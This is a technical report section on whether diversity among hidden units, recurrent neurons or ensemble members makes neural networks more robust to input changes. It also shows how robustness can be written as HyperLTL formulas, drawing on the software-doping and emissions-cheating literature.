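Other things being equal, a given input change may move a network's output less when its hidden units or sub-networks are more diverse, but this holds better for some of the definitions of "diverse" that researchers use than for others. The idea seems natural because a network spreads its work over many hidden units, and a disturbance should do less harm if they respond to it differently.

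| Sense of "diverse" | What differs between units | A common measure |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated errors | how far each unit strays on a given occasion | the pairwise correlation ρ of the errors |
| Different sensitivity directions | which input changes move the unit most | the angle between the units' gradients |
| Different unit parameters | fixed properties, such as how slowly the unit reacts | the variance of the parameter across units |

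A network can be diverse in one sense and uniform in another. For example, a hundred identical copies of a unit, each with its own electrical noise, have uncorrelated errors but the same parameters and the same gradient, which is the list of the unit's slopes with respect to each input.

### Random errors

Suppose n units all estimate the same quantity and the network outputs their average. Each unit has a random error with mean zero and variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. To get the variance of the average, we add up the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances and divide by n²:

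(nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²) / n² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With σ² = 1 and n = 100, the variance is 0.01 if the errors are uncorrelated, but 0.208 if ρ = 0.2, which is slightly more than five independent units would give. Adding units barely reduces the variance when ρ = 0.2, because the term ρ does not depend on n, and even a million units would leave a variance of 0.2.

The correlation depends on where the errors come from. If each unit has its own independent noise, the errors are uncorrelated whatever the units compute. But a change in the input reaches all the units at once, and a small change Δx moves unit i by about g_i·Δx, where g_i is the unit's gradient. If the components of Δx are random, independent and equally large on average, the correlation between two units' errors is the cosine of the angle between their gradients. The errors are then uncorrelated if the gradients are perpendicular,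 while units with the same gradient have ρ = 1, so averaging them does not reduce the error.

### Worst-case changes

Standard robustness has to hold for the most damaging input change within ε, so a small variance is not enough. For example, the units h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂ have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each has a sensitivity of 1, meaning that its output changes by at most the size of the input change. Their average has the gradient (0.5, 0.5). Under the L2 norm, its sensitivity is the length of this vector, √0.5 ≈ 0.71. Under the L∞ norm, it is the sum of the absolute slopes, which is still 1, because an attacker can raise both inputs by ε at once.

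If n units each read a different input, their average has a sensitivity of 1/√n in L2 and 1 in L∞. For n = 100, independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on every input gives the output a standard deviation of 0.01. An attacker who raises every input by 0.1 moves the output by 0.1, ten times that standard deviation.

The L∞ sensitivity falls only if the gradients have opposite signs on some input. For example, units with gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) each have an L∞ sensitivity of 2, while their average has the gradient (1, 0) and a sensitivity of 1. If the gradients cancel completely, the output no longer depends on the input, so it is robust but useless, like the output of a constant network.

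Averaging also does not guarantee lower sensitivity than the best unit alone. If the gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 3), the plain average has an L2 sensitivity of 1.58, compared with 1 for the first unit. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 reduce it to 0.95. The method in *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) searches for good weights when combining whole networks, because equal weights cannot guarantee a better result if there are few models to choose from.

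### What the readout can undo

So far the output has been an average, but a trained output layer can use any weights. Suppose the output is 10h₁ − 9h₂. If both units compute x₁, the output is 10x₁ − 9x₁ = x₁ and the sensitivity is 1. If the units are diverse, with h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂, the gradient is (10, −9) and the sensitivity is 13.5 in L2 and 19 in L∞. Changing the inputs by (0.1, −0.1) then moves the output by 1.9, nearly ten times the tolerance δ = 0.2 of the running example.

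Random errors behave the same way. With these weights, the variance of the output is σ²(181 − 180ρ). It is σ² when the errors are identical and 181σ² when they are uncorrelated. For general weights w_i, the variance is

σ²[(1 − ρ)·Σw_i² + ρ·(Σw_i)²],

so a lower correlation helps only if (Σw_i)² exceeds Σw_i². This always holds if at least two weights are positive and none is negative.

The proven part of the claim therefore concerns weighted averages. If the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, the output's sensitivity is at most the weighted mean of the units' sensitivities, in any norm, and a lower correlation between the units' errors reduces the output's variance. Neither statement holds for an arbitrary readout without a limit on its weights.

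A more basic objection is that robustness to input changes depends only on the function from inputs to outputs, so two networks that compute the same function are equally robust, however diverse their hidden units are. Suppose the output should equal x₂. A network with hidden units x₁ and x₂ can copy the second unit, while a network with the nearly identical units x₁ and x₁ + 0.1x₂ has to subtract the first from the second and multiply by 10. Both networks output x₂, so they respond to input changes in the same way.

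The diverse and uniform networks differ in how they respond to noise in their units. If each unit has independent noise of variance σ², the output variance is σ² for the diverse network and 200σ² for the uniform one. Diversity thus protects against internal noise by allowing a readout with small weights. It can affect robustness to input perturbations only indirectly, by changing which function the network learns.

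### Diverse time constants

We can test parameter diversity in the running example by replacing its single unit, which has a factor of 0.5, with two units that have factors 0.3 and 0.7, and taking their average as the output. The mean factor is still 0.5. If every input rises by 0.1, the gaps in the two units approach 0.1/0.7 ≈ 0.143 and 0.1/0.3 ≈ 0.333, so the output gap approaches 0.238. It passes δ = 0.2 at the fifth step, whereas the original network's gap never does. Diversity removes robustness here because raising one factor to 0.7 increases the gap more than lowering the other to 0.3 reduces it.

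The result depends on how the units scale their inputs. If each unit instead computes a running average, h_t = a·h_(t−1) + (1 − a)·x_t, the bound on its gap is ε for every factor a, so varying a across units does not change the worst case.

Golmohammadi, Luboeinski and Tetzlaff (2024), in *Robust and Efficient Enriched Representation with Intrinsic Neuronal Heterogeneity*, ran the most extensive comparison of heterogeneous and homogeneous recurrent networks covered here. Their standard network had 250 neurons with random, fixed connections, and they trained only a linear readout. They drew the neurons' time constants, which determine how slowly a neuron follows its input, from a log-normal distribution with mean 1 and variance h, where h was 0, 0.1, 1 or 10 depending on the network. With h = 0, all neurons had the same time constant.

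The input was a chaotic three-dimensional signal. Each of the 882 tasks was to reproduce one component of the signal at an earlier or later time, raised to a power between 1 and 6. The score was 1 for a perfect match and 0 for chance level.

Heterogeneous networks scored higher on average at every noise level tested, from none to noise five times as strong as the signal. They also needed fewer neurons. A highly heterogeneous network of 50 neurons outperformed a homogeneous one of 500. This held both for networks whose neurons exchange continuous values and for spiking networks, whose neurons send brief pulses.

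This is good evidence that varied time constants make such networks more accurate under noise, but it doesn't test robustness in the sense of a bounded change in output. Each neuron had independent noise, while all received the same clean input. The heterogeneous networks also scored higher without noise, which accounts for part of their lead at high noise.

Some of the gain may come from shorter time constants rather than from their diversity. In a log-normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 10, the median is about 0.3, so most neurons in the most heterogeneous network react much faster than those in the homogeneous one. Golmohammadi and colleagues found that both kinds of network did better with a mean below 1, and that a homogeneous network performs well with a suitable time constant. Heterogeneity still improved the score at each mean they tried. Their explanation is that a wide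 spread ensures some neurons are close to the right time scale when nobody knows it in advance.

The effect also depends on the shape of the distribution. Scores improved steadily with variance under the long-tailed log-normal and gamma distributions, but not under uniform or normal ones. In a decision-making task, homogeneous networks with short time constants outperformed the heterogeneous ones.

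Parameter diversity improved performance in both the continuous and the spiking networks that Golmohammadi and colleagues studied, but richer hidden states don't explain both improvements. The participation ratio, an estimate of how many independent dimensions the hidden states occupy, rose with diversity in the continuous networks and fell in the spiking ones. The overlap between the hidden states and the signals the tasks required rose in both.

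#### Memory and identical weights

In *Heterogeneous Neuronal and Synaptic Dynamics for Spike-Efficient Unsupervised Learning*, Chakraborty and Mukhopadhyay (2023) prove, under simplifying assumptions, that more heterogeneity in a spiking network's neuron parameters means less correlated neuron states and a higher memory capacity. They measure heterogeneity by the determinant of the covariance matrix of these parameters. Memory capacity measures how well linear readouts can reconstruct past inputs. It is the squared correlation between the reconstruction and the true input, summed over all delays.

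The determinant is zero if any one parameter is the same in every neuron, even if all the others vary widely. More importantly, the theorem does not concern robustness. A longer memory can reduce robustness, as it did when the factor in the running example rose to 0.99.

In *Reservoir Computing Approach to Robust Computation using Unreliable Nanoscale Networks*, Goudarzi, Lakin and Stefanovic (2014) found a case where the more regular network was more robust. They compared ring networks, in which all connections have the same weight, with networks whose connections are random and differ in sign. At every step, they perturbed about 2% of the connections with noise that had a standard deviation of 0.01. Each network had 100 units and had to compute a nonlinear function of the last ten inputs and outputs.

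Summed over all the settings tested, the ring networks' error rose by 26%, from 28.71 to 36.10, and the random networks' error rose by 33%, from 32.02 to 42.62. On Goudarzi and colleagues' measure, which sums the logarithms of the error ratios, the rings were 1.47 times as robust. The difference was small in the best settings because noise hardly affected either kind of network.

They suggest that a ring limits the damage because each unit passes its noise to only one other unit. In a random network, one faulty connection affects many units, and the units' states also become more correlated. If they are right, the ring withstood noise better because its units' responses were more diverse, even though its weights were identical. They had not yet tested this explanation, and they studied noise in the connections rather than in the input.

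### Averaging noisy copies

Averaging identical units can help as long as their noise differs. In *Ensemble Reservoir Computing for Physical Systems*, Nakamura, Kubota and colleagues (2026) feed the same input to many copies of one recurrent system and train a readout on the average of their states. They prove that if the noise is independent across copies, the average over infinitely many copies depends only on the input history.

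In a simulation with 30 hidden units, noise reduced the memory capacity by 81% from its original value of about 24. Averaging 500,000 copies restored it. Another version of the system was built from 60 spin-torque oscillators, tiny magnetic devices that use little power but are noisy. Averaging raised its score on an error-detection task from 67.3% to 99.4%.

The variance formula with ρ = 0 explains most of the simulated result. Averaging 60 copies reduces the standard deviation of independent noise by a factor of √60, or about 7.7. In the hardware, averaging also removed each oscillator's own rhythm, because the oscillators were at different points in their cycles. This works only if the copies don't synchronize.

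Averaging over copies does not protect against an error in their shared input. Every copy receives the same wrong value, so their responses shift together and the average shifts too. The method defends against unreliable components, but neither the noise nor the averaging changes what an attacker can achieve by altering the input.

### Noise in the hidden states during training

Noise can also make a network more robust if engineers add it during training and remove it afterwards. Consider the running example with a general factor a in place of 0.5, and add independent noise of variance s² to the state at every step. This adds

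s²(1 + a² + a⁴ + …)

to the average squared error, which approaches s²/(1 − a²). The extra error is 1.33s² for a = 0.5 and 5.26s² for a = 0.9. Training that minimises the total error therefore has a reason to prefer smaller factors, which also dampen input changes sooner.

Lim, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove that when the noise is small, training with noise in the hidden states is, on average, approximately the same as training without noise but with an added penalty. The penalty grows with the influence of earlier hidden states on later ones. Their theorem requires smooth functions, so it does not cover ReLU networks.

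They tested the method on handwritten digits, which the network receives one pixel at a time over 784 steps. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of networks with 128 hidden units, averaged over ten random seeds. The attack takes a single step along the sign of the slope, as in the panda example.

| Noise added to hidden states | Clean digits | Random noise, s.d. 0.3 | Attack of size 0.1 | Attack of size 0.15 |
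|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2 | 47.1 | 58.9 | 37.1 |
| Weaker | 99.1 | 62.9 | 79.6 | 58.3 |
| Stronger | 99.1 | 73.5 | 86.8 | 70.6 |

The improvement is large, with almost no loss of accuracy. However, a single-step attack is weak, and a stronger one might considerably lower the figures in the last two columns. The mechanism that Lim and colleagues identify reduces each state's influence on the next whether or not the units are diverse.

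### Ensembles trained to be diverse

An ensemble is a group of complete networks whose answers are combined, usually by averaging their scores or by majority vote. The argument for diversity looks strongest for ensembles because the combined answer is often a true average. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that if an attack fools the members independently, the probability that it fools the majority falls exponentially with their number. A similar bound holds if their failures are weakly correlated. If each member independently has a 30% chance of failing, a majority of three fails with a probability of 21.6% and a majority of eleven with 7.8%.

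An attacker who knows all the members, however, can look for one change that fools many of them, and their errors are then no longer independent. Suppose three linear classifiers each depend on a different input, and changing that input by 1 fools the classifier. To change the majority vote, the attacker has to fool two of them, which takes an L2 change of √2 instead of 1, although the L∞ change is still 1. Averages of units show the same pattern.

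#### The 2019 defence

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang et al., 2019) is the best-known attempt to train an ensemble for diversity. Its measure ignores the correct class and compares how the members distribute the remaining probability. Each member's remaining probabilities form a vector, which is scaled to length 1, and the diversity is the squared volume that these vectors span. Suppose two networks both recognise a 7. If one gives all its remaining probability to 1 and the other gives all of its to 9, their vectors are perpendicular and the diversity is 1. If both give it all to 9, the diversity is 0. Training rewards high diversity, in the hope that a change to the input that fools one member will not fool the others.

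Averaging networks that make different errors can help in a limited way. Suppose two networks classify an image of a 7. Both give 7 the probability p, but one gives the rest to 1 and the other gives it to 9. In the average, 1 and 9 each get only (1 − p)/2, so 7 remains the top class until p falls below 1/3, whereas a single network changes its answer at 1/2. The average score for 7 still falls as fast as it does in each network, so averaging improves class robustness but not standard robustness for that score. An attacker may also push both networks towards the same wrong class, which removes the gain.

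In 2020 Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues tested this defence and twelve others with adaptive attacks, each designed for a particular defence, and got past all thirteen. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) criticises earlier work on diverse ensembles for evaluating them only against existing attacks, without certifying any of them.

#### Diverse gradients

Another approach, from *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019), penalises ensemble members whose gradients point in similar directions. A heavier penalty makes the ensemble more robust but less accurate on clean images. The approach is closer to the mathematics above, but gradients describe a network only very near a given point. *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) proposes a gradient-based rating of ensembles and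 explicitly assumes that each network is approximately linear. Such a rating would usually not flag the spike network from the background section as vulnerable.

Later methods had mixed success. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reviews several and notes that one, which diversifies ensemble members by boosting their margins, did no better than earlier defences.

### Certified ensembles

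Randomised smoothing turns tolerance to random noise into a guarantee against every small change. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to many copies of the input and answers with the class that the network gives most often. If that class wins with probability p > 0.5, no change to the input with an L2 length below

s·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With s = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.64 for p = 0.9 and 1.16 for p = 0.99. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier and not to the original network. Because the certifier estimates p from samples, it also holds only with a chosen confidence, typically 99.9%.

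An ensemble can increase p by giving more consistent answers under noise. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) derives the same variance formula as above for the lead of the winning class. Its ensembles averaged networks that differed only in their random seed. On CIFAR-10, with s = 0.5, an ensemble of ten had an average certified radius of 0.648, compared with 0.535 for a single network. For networks already trained against attacks, the gain was smaller, from 0.707 to 0.730.

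Three to five networks gave most of the improvement. The variance formula predicts this, because n members achieve a fraction 1 − 1/n of the largest possible reduction in variance, whatever the correlation between members. This fraction is 67% for three members and 80% for five. Extra computation alone does not explain the gain. In one modelled case, going from one network to 50 increased the expected certified radius by 191%, while testing a single network on 50 times as many noisy copies of the input increased it by 28%.

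#### Does training for diversity add anything?

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, prove a condition that combines gradients with confidence. Let m_j be member j's lead for the correct class over some rival, g_j the gradient of that lead, and w_j the member's positive weight. If the members are linear, the weighted average keeps its answer for all changes with an L2 length below r exactly when, for every rival,

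r·‖Σw_j·g_j‖ ≤ Σw_j·m_j.

For two members with leads of 1 and gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), the largest such r is 1.41, compared with 1 for either member alone. The condition is not exact for curved functions. If the slopes change by at most β per unit of distance, there is a margin of uncertainty of βr²·Σw_j on either side. An ordinary network can have a very large β, but smoothing limits it.

Yang and colleagues describe diverse gradients and large leads as necessary and sufficient for a robust ensemble, but the inequality only requires the combined gradient to be small compared with the combined lead. Diversity can make the combined gradient small, but so can small individual gradients. For example, two identical members with gradient (0.1, 0) and a lead of 1 have no diversity, yet their certified radius is 10.

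Their training method adds two penalties, one for the length of the sum of two members' gradients and one for small leads. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that the smoothed classifiers provably label correctly at each L2 radius. The ensembles have three members.

| Basic training | Classifier | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With random noise | single network | 78.9 | 47.4 | 13.6 | 7.3 |
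| With random noise | plain average | 80.8 | 53.6 | 15.9 | 8.9 |
| With random noise | diversity-trained average | 81.5 | 57.9 | 24.9 | 16.4 |
| Against attacks | single network | 68.9 | 54.4 | 21.9 | 15.7 |
| Against attacks | plain average | 71.8 | 57.8 | 24.2 | 16.0 |
| Against attacks | diversity-trained average | 72.6 | 60.2 | 30.3 | 20.3 |

At radius 1.5, a plain average adds only about two percentage points to the single network's certified accuracy, and the special training adds another six to nine. These figures are certified, so a better attack cannot overturn them as one did the 2019 defence. Yang and colleagues also adapted the penalties of Pang and colleagues and of Kariyappa and Qureshi to the same setting. Certified accuracy at large radii was 6 to 10 points lower with those penalties than with Yang and colleagues' own.

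It is less certain how much of the gain comes from diversity. The gradient penalty falls when two gradients point in opposite directions, but also when both are short, and the other penalty is unrelated to diversity. Each penalty helped when tested alone, and the gradient penalty mattered more at larger radii. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the method raised certified accuracy at radius 3 from 14.4% to 18.4% for networks trained with random noise, but reduced accuracy at radius 0 from 58.2% to 52.2%.

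Combining certified networks does not automatically produce a certified ensemble. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022) examines cascades, which run their members in order and return the first certified answer. Suppose the first member has no certificate for a picture and the second certifies "cat", so the cascade returns "cat" and labels it robust. For a slightly different picture, the first member may certify "dog", which changes the cascade's answer. The cascade's certificate is then wrong even though each member's is correct, because the small change also affected which member gave the answer.

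## Writing robustness as an always-formula over pairs of runs

For a network with memory, standard robustness means that the outputs of two runs stay close for as long as their inputs have stayed close. A temporal formula about one run at a time can express this if the reference run is fixed, but the formula has to compare two runs if any run can be the reference.

### A fixed reference run

Take the running example, h_t = 0.5·h_(t−1) + x_t with y_t = h_t, and fix the reference inputs 1, 0, 2, 0, 0, and so on. The reference outputs are then known constants: 1, 0.5, 2.25, 1.125 and so on. At each step of any other run, two conditions are either true or false:

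- **I**: the input is within ε of the reference input at the same step.
- **O**: the output is within δ of the reference output at the same step.

The network is robust around the reference run if every run satisfies

G I → G O.

This is an ordinary formula of linear temporal logic (LTL), because whether I and O hold depends only on the run under test and the step number. With ε = 0.1, the run on inputs 1.1, 0.1, 2.1, 0.1 and so on satisfies the formula for δ = 0.2 but is a counterexample for δ = 0.17, because its third output is 0.175 above the reference.

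The constants change from step to step, so a checking tool needs access to them. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023), who look for hidden functions in software, attach the reference run to the run under test as extra components of its data. The same method works for any finite number of reference runs.

### Why formulas about single runs are not enough

No LTL formula can express global robustness, where the reference run is a variable. An LTL formula allows or forbids each run on its own, and the section on the whole input space showed that no such rule can distinguish robust networks from fragile ones.

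The argument applies to any logic that evaluates each run separately, however expressive it is. *Flavors of Quantifiers in Hyperlogics* (2025) gives the example of QPTL, which extends LTL so that it can also count steps, as in "the output is zero at every even step", but still cannot compare runs.

Computation tree logic (CTL) has the path quantifiers A, "on every path", and E, "on some path", but each quantifier starts a new path and drops the previous one. In *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014) point out that even CTL*, which combines CTL with LTL, never has more than one path in scope.

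CTL can sometimes get around this by listing cases. If the only possible outputs are 0 and 1, and X means "at the next step", then "AX(output 0) or AX(output 1)" is true exactly when all runs have the same next output. For runs of unlimited length, no finite list is enough. For example, some systems take either a or b as their first input, where a and b are within ε of each other, and then output 1 at one step and 0 at all others. If the 1 comes at step n after input a and step m after input b, the system is robust for δ = 0.2 only if n = m.

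Suppose a CTL formula has k subformulas. The state that the system reaches after input b satisfies one of at most 2^k combinations of them. Among any 2^k + 1 steps at which the 1 could appear, two steps n and m must therefore give the same combination. The truth of a CTL formula in the starting state depends only on that state's own label and on which subformulas hold in the next states. The formula therefore has the same truth value for the robust system, where the 1 appears at step n after both inputs, and for the fragile one, where it appears at step n after a and step m after b.

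A logic can thus be linear or branching regardless of how many runs it can relate, and *The Hierarchy of Hyperlogics* (2020) classifies temporal logics by these two properties independently.

### Two repairs: pair the network or name the runs

From here on, I means that the two inputs at the current step differ by at most ε, and O means that the two outputs differ by at most δ.

One repair changes the system: the formula describes the paired system, with both copies starting in the same state, so the quantifier A covers all pairs of runs. To record whether the inputs have been close so far, we add a single bit c. It starts as true and becomes false permanently at the first step where the inputs differ by more than ε. Robustness is then

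AG(c → O).

In the running example, the state of the paired system is (h, h′, c), and the formula requires |h − h′| ≤ 0.2 in every reachable state where c is true. The formula holds because of the 0.2 bound from the section on networks with memory.

A ranges over pairs of runs, and G ranges over the steps of one pair. In the unstable network with factor 1.1 instead of 0.5, again with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, a pair of identical runs satisfies G O, and every pair with close first inputs satisfies O at step one. The violation appears only in a pair of different runs at step two or later, so checking every pair only at step one, or every step of only an identical pair, would miss it.

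The other repair changes the logic instead of the network. HyperLTL, which Clarkson and colleagues introduced, extends LTL with quantifiers over named runs at the front of the formula. For example, ∀π ∀π′ means "for every run π and every run π′", and each basic statement is labeled with the run it refers to. The temporal operators move all named runs forward together, so the formula always compares the runs at the same step. A related logic, HyperCTL*, also allows quantifiers inside the formula, but expressing robustness does not require this.

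Their examples come from computer security. A program satisfies observational determinism if any two runs that give a user without clearance the same initial input also show that user the same outputs forever:

∀π ∀π′: (public inputs equal at the first step) → G(public outputs equal).

If this holds, the user cannot learn a secret from the outputs. Robustness replaces "equal" with "close". It also has to handle new inputs at every step, so we must choose how the conditions on inputs and outputs interact over time.

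### Three candidate formulas

Each of these candidates follows the quantifiers ∀π ∀π′:

| Name used here | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise | G(I → O) | at every step where the inputs are close, the outputs are close |
| Whole-run | G I → G O | if the inputs are close at every step, so are the outputs |
| Weak-until | O W ¬I | the outputs are close at every step before the inputs first differ by more than ε |

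On any given pair of runs, the stepwise formula implies the weak-until formula, which implies the whole-run formula.

#### The stepwise formula is too strict

Suppose two runs of the running example have inputs that differ by 1 at step one and agree afterwards.

| Step | Inputs | Outputs | Output gap | I | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 | false | false |
| 2 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.5 | true | false |
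| 3 | 0 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 0.25 | true | false |
| 4 | 0 and 0 | 0.125 and 0.25 | 0.125 | true | true |

At step two the inputs are identical but the outputs still differ by 0.5, so the stepwise formula is false even though the network is robust for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2. The formula does not account for earlier inputs, and a network with memory may still be responding to a large difference between them. Earlier differences do not affect a feedforward network that handles each input separately, so the formula is correct for such a network.

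The other two formulas are true of this pair, because the inputs are already too far apart at step one.

#### The whole-run formula can excuse an early violation

Two runs of the unstable network h_t = 1.1·h_(t−1) + x_t have inputs that differ by 0.1 at steps one and two and by 1 at step three. The output gap is 0.1 at step one and 0.21 at step two, which exceeds δ = 0.2 although the inputs have been close up to that point. The weak-until formula is therefore false at step two. The whole-run formula is true because it restricts the outputs only if the inputs are close at every step, and they are not close at step three, even though that difference cannot have caused the error at step two.

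If any pair of runs violates the weak-until formula, then some pair also violates the whole-run formula. Suppose a pair violates the weak-until formula at step k, so its inputs are close up to step k and its outputs are too far apart at step k. We can build a new pair by keeping the first k inputs of both runs and giving the second run the same inputs as the first from step k + 1 onwards. The outputs up to step k stay the same because they do not depend on later inputs. The new pair therefore has close inputs at every step but outputs that are too far apart at step k, which violates the whole-run formula. In the example, it is enough to change the third input so that both runs receive the same value.

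For a deterministic network, the two formulas therefore give the same result under ∀π ∀π′, provided that the two runs can always continue with close inputs. In a physical system they sometimes cannot. Biewer and colleagues' 2023 paper describes a fuel-consumption test in which a car wastes so much fuel on a slightly altered driving profile that its tank runs empty before the end. The speed, which is the input here, then stays at zero, and no continuation remains close to the official test. The weak-until formula detects the excessive consumption, but the whole-run formula does not. The two can also differ on a fixed collection of recorded runs, which may not contain the pair needed for the argument above.

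#### Why weak until is the better default

A violation of the weak-until formula is visible after finitely many steps, and later steps cannot undo it, so a monitor can report it at once. A monitor watching a single pair of runs can never report a violation of the whole-run formula, because the inputs might still move apart later and make the formula true.

The weak-until formula also has a gap, because it stops constraining the outputs after one large input difference, even if the inputs agree for the next thousand steps. If a network reads from a noisy sensor, one faulty reading would end the guarantee.

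A requirement about recovery can fill this gap. If all inputs to the running example lie between −1 and 1, any two of its states are at most 4 apart. After six consecutive steps with close inputs, the distance is at most 4·0.5⁶ + 0.2·(1 − 0.5⁶), or about 0.26. The network therefore also satisfies the formula "always, if the inputs have been close for the last six steps, the outputs are within 0.3".

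### Robust cleanness, a worked precedent

Researchers in software verification developed the weak-until formula in detail after the diesel emissions scandal, in which car makers installed software that reduced pollution during official tests but not on the road. *Is your software on dope?* (D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues, 2017) calls such hidden functions software doping and gives several definitions of a "clean" program, of which robust cleanness is the closest to robustness.

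It rests on a contract between the manufacturer and society or the user. The table translates the contract into the terms of this report.

| Part of the contract | Role in robustness |
|---|---|
| a set of standard inputs | the input sequences that may serve as the reference |
| a distance between inputs and one between outputs | the norms |
| κ_i, the input tolerance | ε |
| κ_o, the output tolerance | δ |

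The contract can also list parameters across which behaviour should be the same. For a printer, these would be the compatible ink cartridges, so a printer that rejects another maker's compatible cartridge violates the contract.

A reactive program, which keeps receiving inputs and producing outputs, is robustly clean if it meets a condition for every standard input sequence i, every other input sequence i′, standard or not, and every step k. If i and i′ have been within κ_i of each other at all steps up to k, their outputs at step k must be within κ_o of each other. This is local robustness if there is only one standard input sequence, and global robustness if all input sequences are standard. A contract can also cover cases between these two, such as all officially approved driving profiles and everything near them.

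D'Argenio and colleagues considered a simpler definition that compares whole infinite sequences, but rejected it because, as with the whole-run formula, a late difference in the inputs would excuse an early one in the outputs. They also defend permanently lifting the requirement on outputs after a large input difference. A program may need to shut down when an unusual input could cause harm, and it should not have to resume normal behaviour as soon as the input looks normal again.

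#### Distances that grow with the input change

In a more general definition, the permitted output distance is a function f of the input distance, much as in Lipschitz robustness. The corresponding formula is

G(output distance ≤ f(input distance)).

If both distances are measured only at the current step, this formula has the same problem as the stepwise one. In the four-step table above, the inputs are equal at step two and the outputs differ by 0.5, so f(0) would have to be at least 0.5. The problem disappears if the input distance is the largest input difference so far. The running example then satisfies the formula with f(r) = 2r.

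The definition permits such distances because it applies the distance to the whole sequence up to the current step. D'Argenio and colleagues give HyperLTL formulas only for distances at the current step. They say these formulas can be extended to a fixed number of recent steps, but that this makes the model exponentially larger.

### Nondeterminism: "for all, there exists"

So far, each input sequence has had exactly one run. D'Argenio and colleagues also allow programs whose output depends on chance or on unmodelled physics. A tester with only the finished product can't treat the random draws as an extra input, as the background section does, because the tester has no access to them. Robust cleanness instead compares the sets of possible outputs.

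Suppose a system ignores its input, picks 0 or 1 at random, and outputs that number forever. The outputs of two runs on identical inputs can differ by 1, so a formula beginning ∀π ∀π′ is false for δ = 0.2. Yet changing the input has no effect on the system's possible outputs. Robustness should instead require that each possible output on one input is close to some possible output on the other.

This takes two formulas. With Std(π₁) meaning that the inputs of π₁ are standard, and with the parameters left out, they are:

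∀π₁ ∀π₂ ∃π₂′: Std(π₁) → [π₂′ has the same inputs as π₂, and O(π₁, π₂′) W ¬I(π₁, π₂′)]

∀π₁ ∀π₂ ∃π₁′: Std(π₁) → [π₁′ has the same inputs as π₁, and O(π₁′, π₂) W ¬I(π₁′, π₂)]

In the formula with π₂′, the run π₂ only supplies an input sequence, and π₂′ is the run on those inputs that has to match π₁. Biewer and colleagues (2023) call the two halves lower and upper robust cleanness. The lower half, with π₂′, requires that a small input change not remove any possible behaviour, and the upper half, with π₁′, requires that it not add any. If a system can output 0 or 1 on the standard input but only 0 on a nearby one, it violates the lower half and satisfies the upper half. The upper half matters more for pollution, because the behaviour a doped car adds is high emissions.

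For deterministic programs, π₂′ has to be π₂ and π₁′ has to be π₁, so both formulas reduce to the weak-until formula with ∀π₁ ∀π₂.

D'Argenio and colleagues state that the formulas are equivalent to their definition, but for nondeterministic programs the formulas are stricter. Suppose the possible outputs at the first two steps are (0, 0) or (1, 1) on the standard input and (0, 1) or (1, 0) on a nearby one, with zeros afterwards. Both inputs allow 0 and 1 at each of the first two steps, so the definition, which checks each step separately, holds. But no single run on the nearby input stays close to (0, 0) at both steps, so the formulas are false. Biewer and colleagues later reworded the definition to require one run to stay close at every step, which agrees with the formulas.

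"There exists" also makes the property harder to test. *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns, 2019) gives the example of a random system that should be able to return any input unchanged. A tester who has not seen the matching output after a million attempts may still see it on the next one. With infinitely many inputs to try, testing can neither prove nor refute the property.

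### The emission-control example

D'Argenio and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a toy controller. The input is the throttle position, between 0 and 2, and the official test uses only positions up to 1. The controller injects a dose of cleaning fluid, and the emission of nitrogen oxides is

throttle³ / (2·dose).

The honest program sets the dose to throttle², so the emission is throttle/2. The doped program does the same up to throttle position 1. Above that, it sets the dose to just throttle, so the emission rises to throttle²/2. At full throttle, the honest program emits 1 and the doped program emits 2.

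In the reactive version, the controller stores the previous emission. If that emission was more than half the current throttle position, the honest program increases the dose by 10%. Because the chemistry is uncertain, the actual emission can be anywhere within 10% of the calculated value. The contract sets κ_i = 2 and κ_o = 1.1.

| Program and throttle position | Possible emissions |
|---|---|
| Either program at 1 | 0.41 to 0.55 |
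| Honest program at 2 | 0.82 to 1.1 |
| Doped program at 2 | 1.8 to 2.2 |

The doped program violates the contract because its emissions at full throttle are at least 1.25 above those at position 1. The honest program satisfies it because all its emissions lie between 0 and 1.1.

D'Argenio and colleagues confirmed both results with MCHyper, a model checker for HyperLTL that does not accept formulas mixing "for all" with "there exists". So for the honest program they checked a stronger formula that uses only "for all", which took 22 seconds on a model with 60,648 transitions. For the doped program they fixed the throttle at 2 in one run and at 0.1 or 1 in the other. These checks took up to 102 seconds on a model with 175,944 transitions.

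The example tests only part of the definition. Two throttle positions differ by at most κ_i = 2, so the condition after W never becomes true, and the formula reduces to G(outputs close). The tolerance κ_o = 1.1 equals the full range of the honest program's emissions, so in practice the contract limits how much a car may emit. A smaller κ_i would have tested how the condition on inputs affects the result.

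The HyperLTL formulas also need finitely many input and output values. To express "the outputs are close", D'Argenio and colleagues list all pairs of values that are close enough, so they rounded the throttle to steps of 0.1 and the emissions to steps of 0.05 or 0.00625. For a neural network with real-valued inputs, such a list would be infinite or, after rounding, often far too long.

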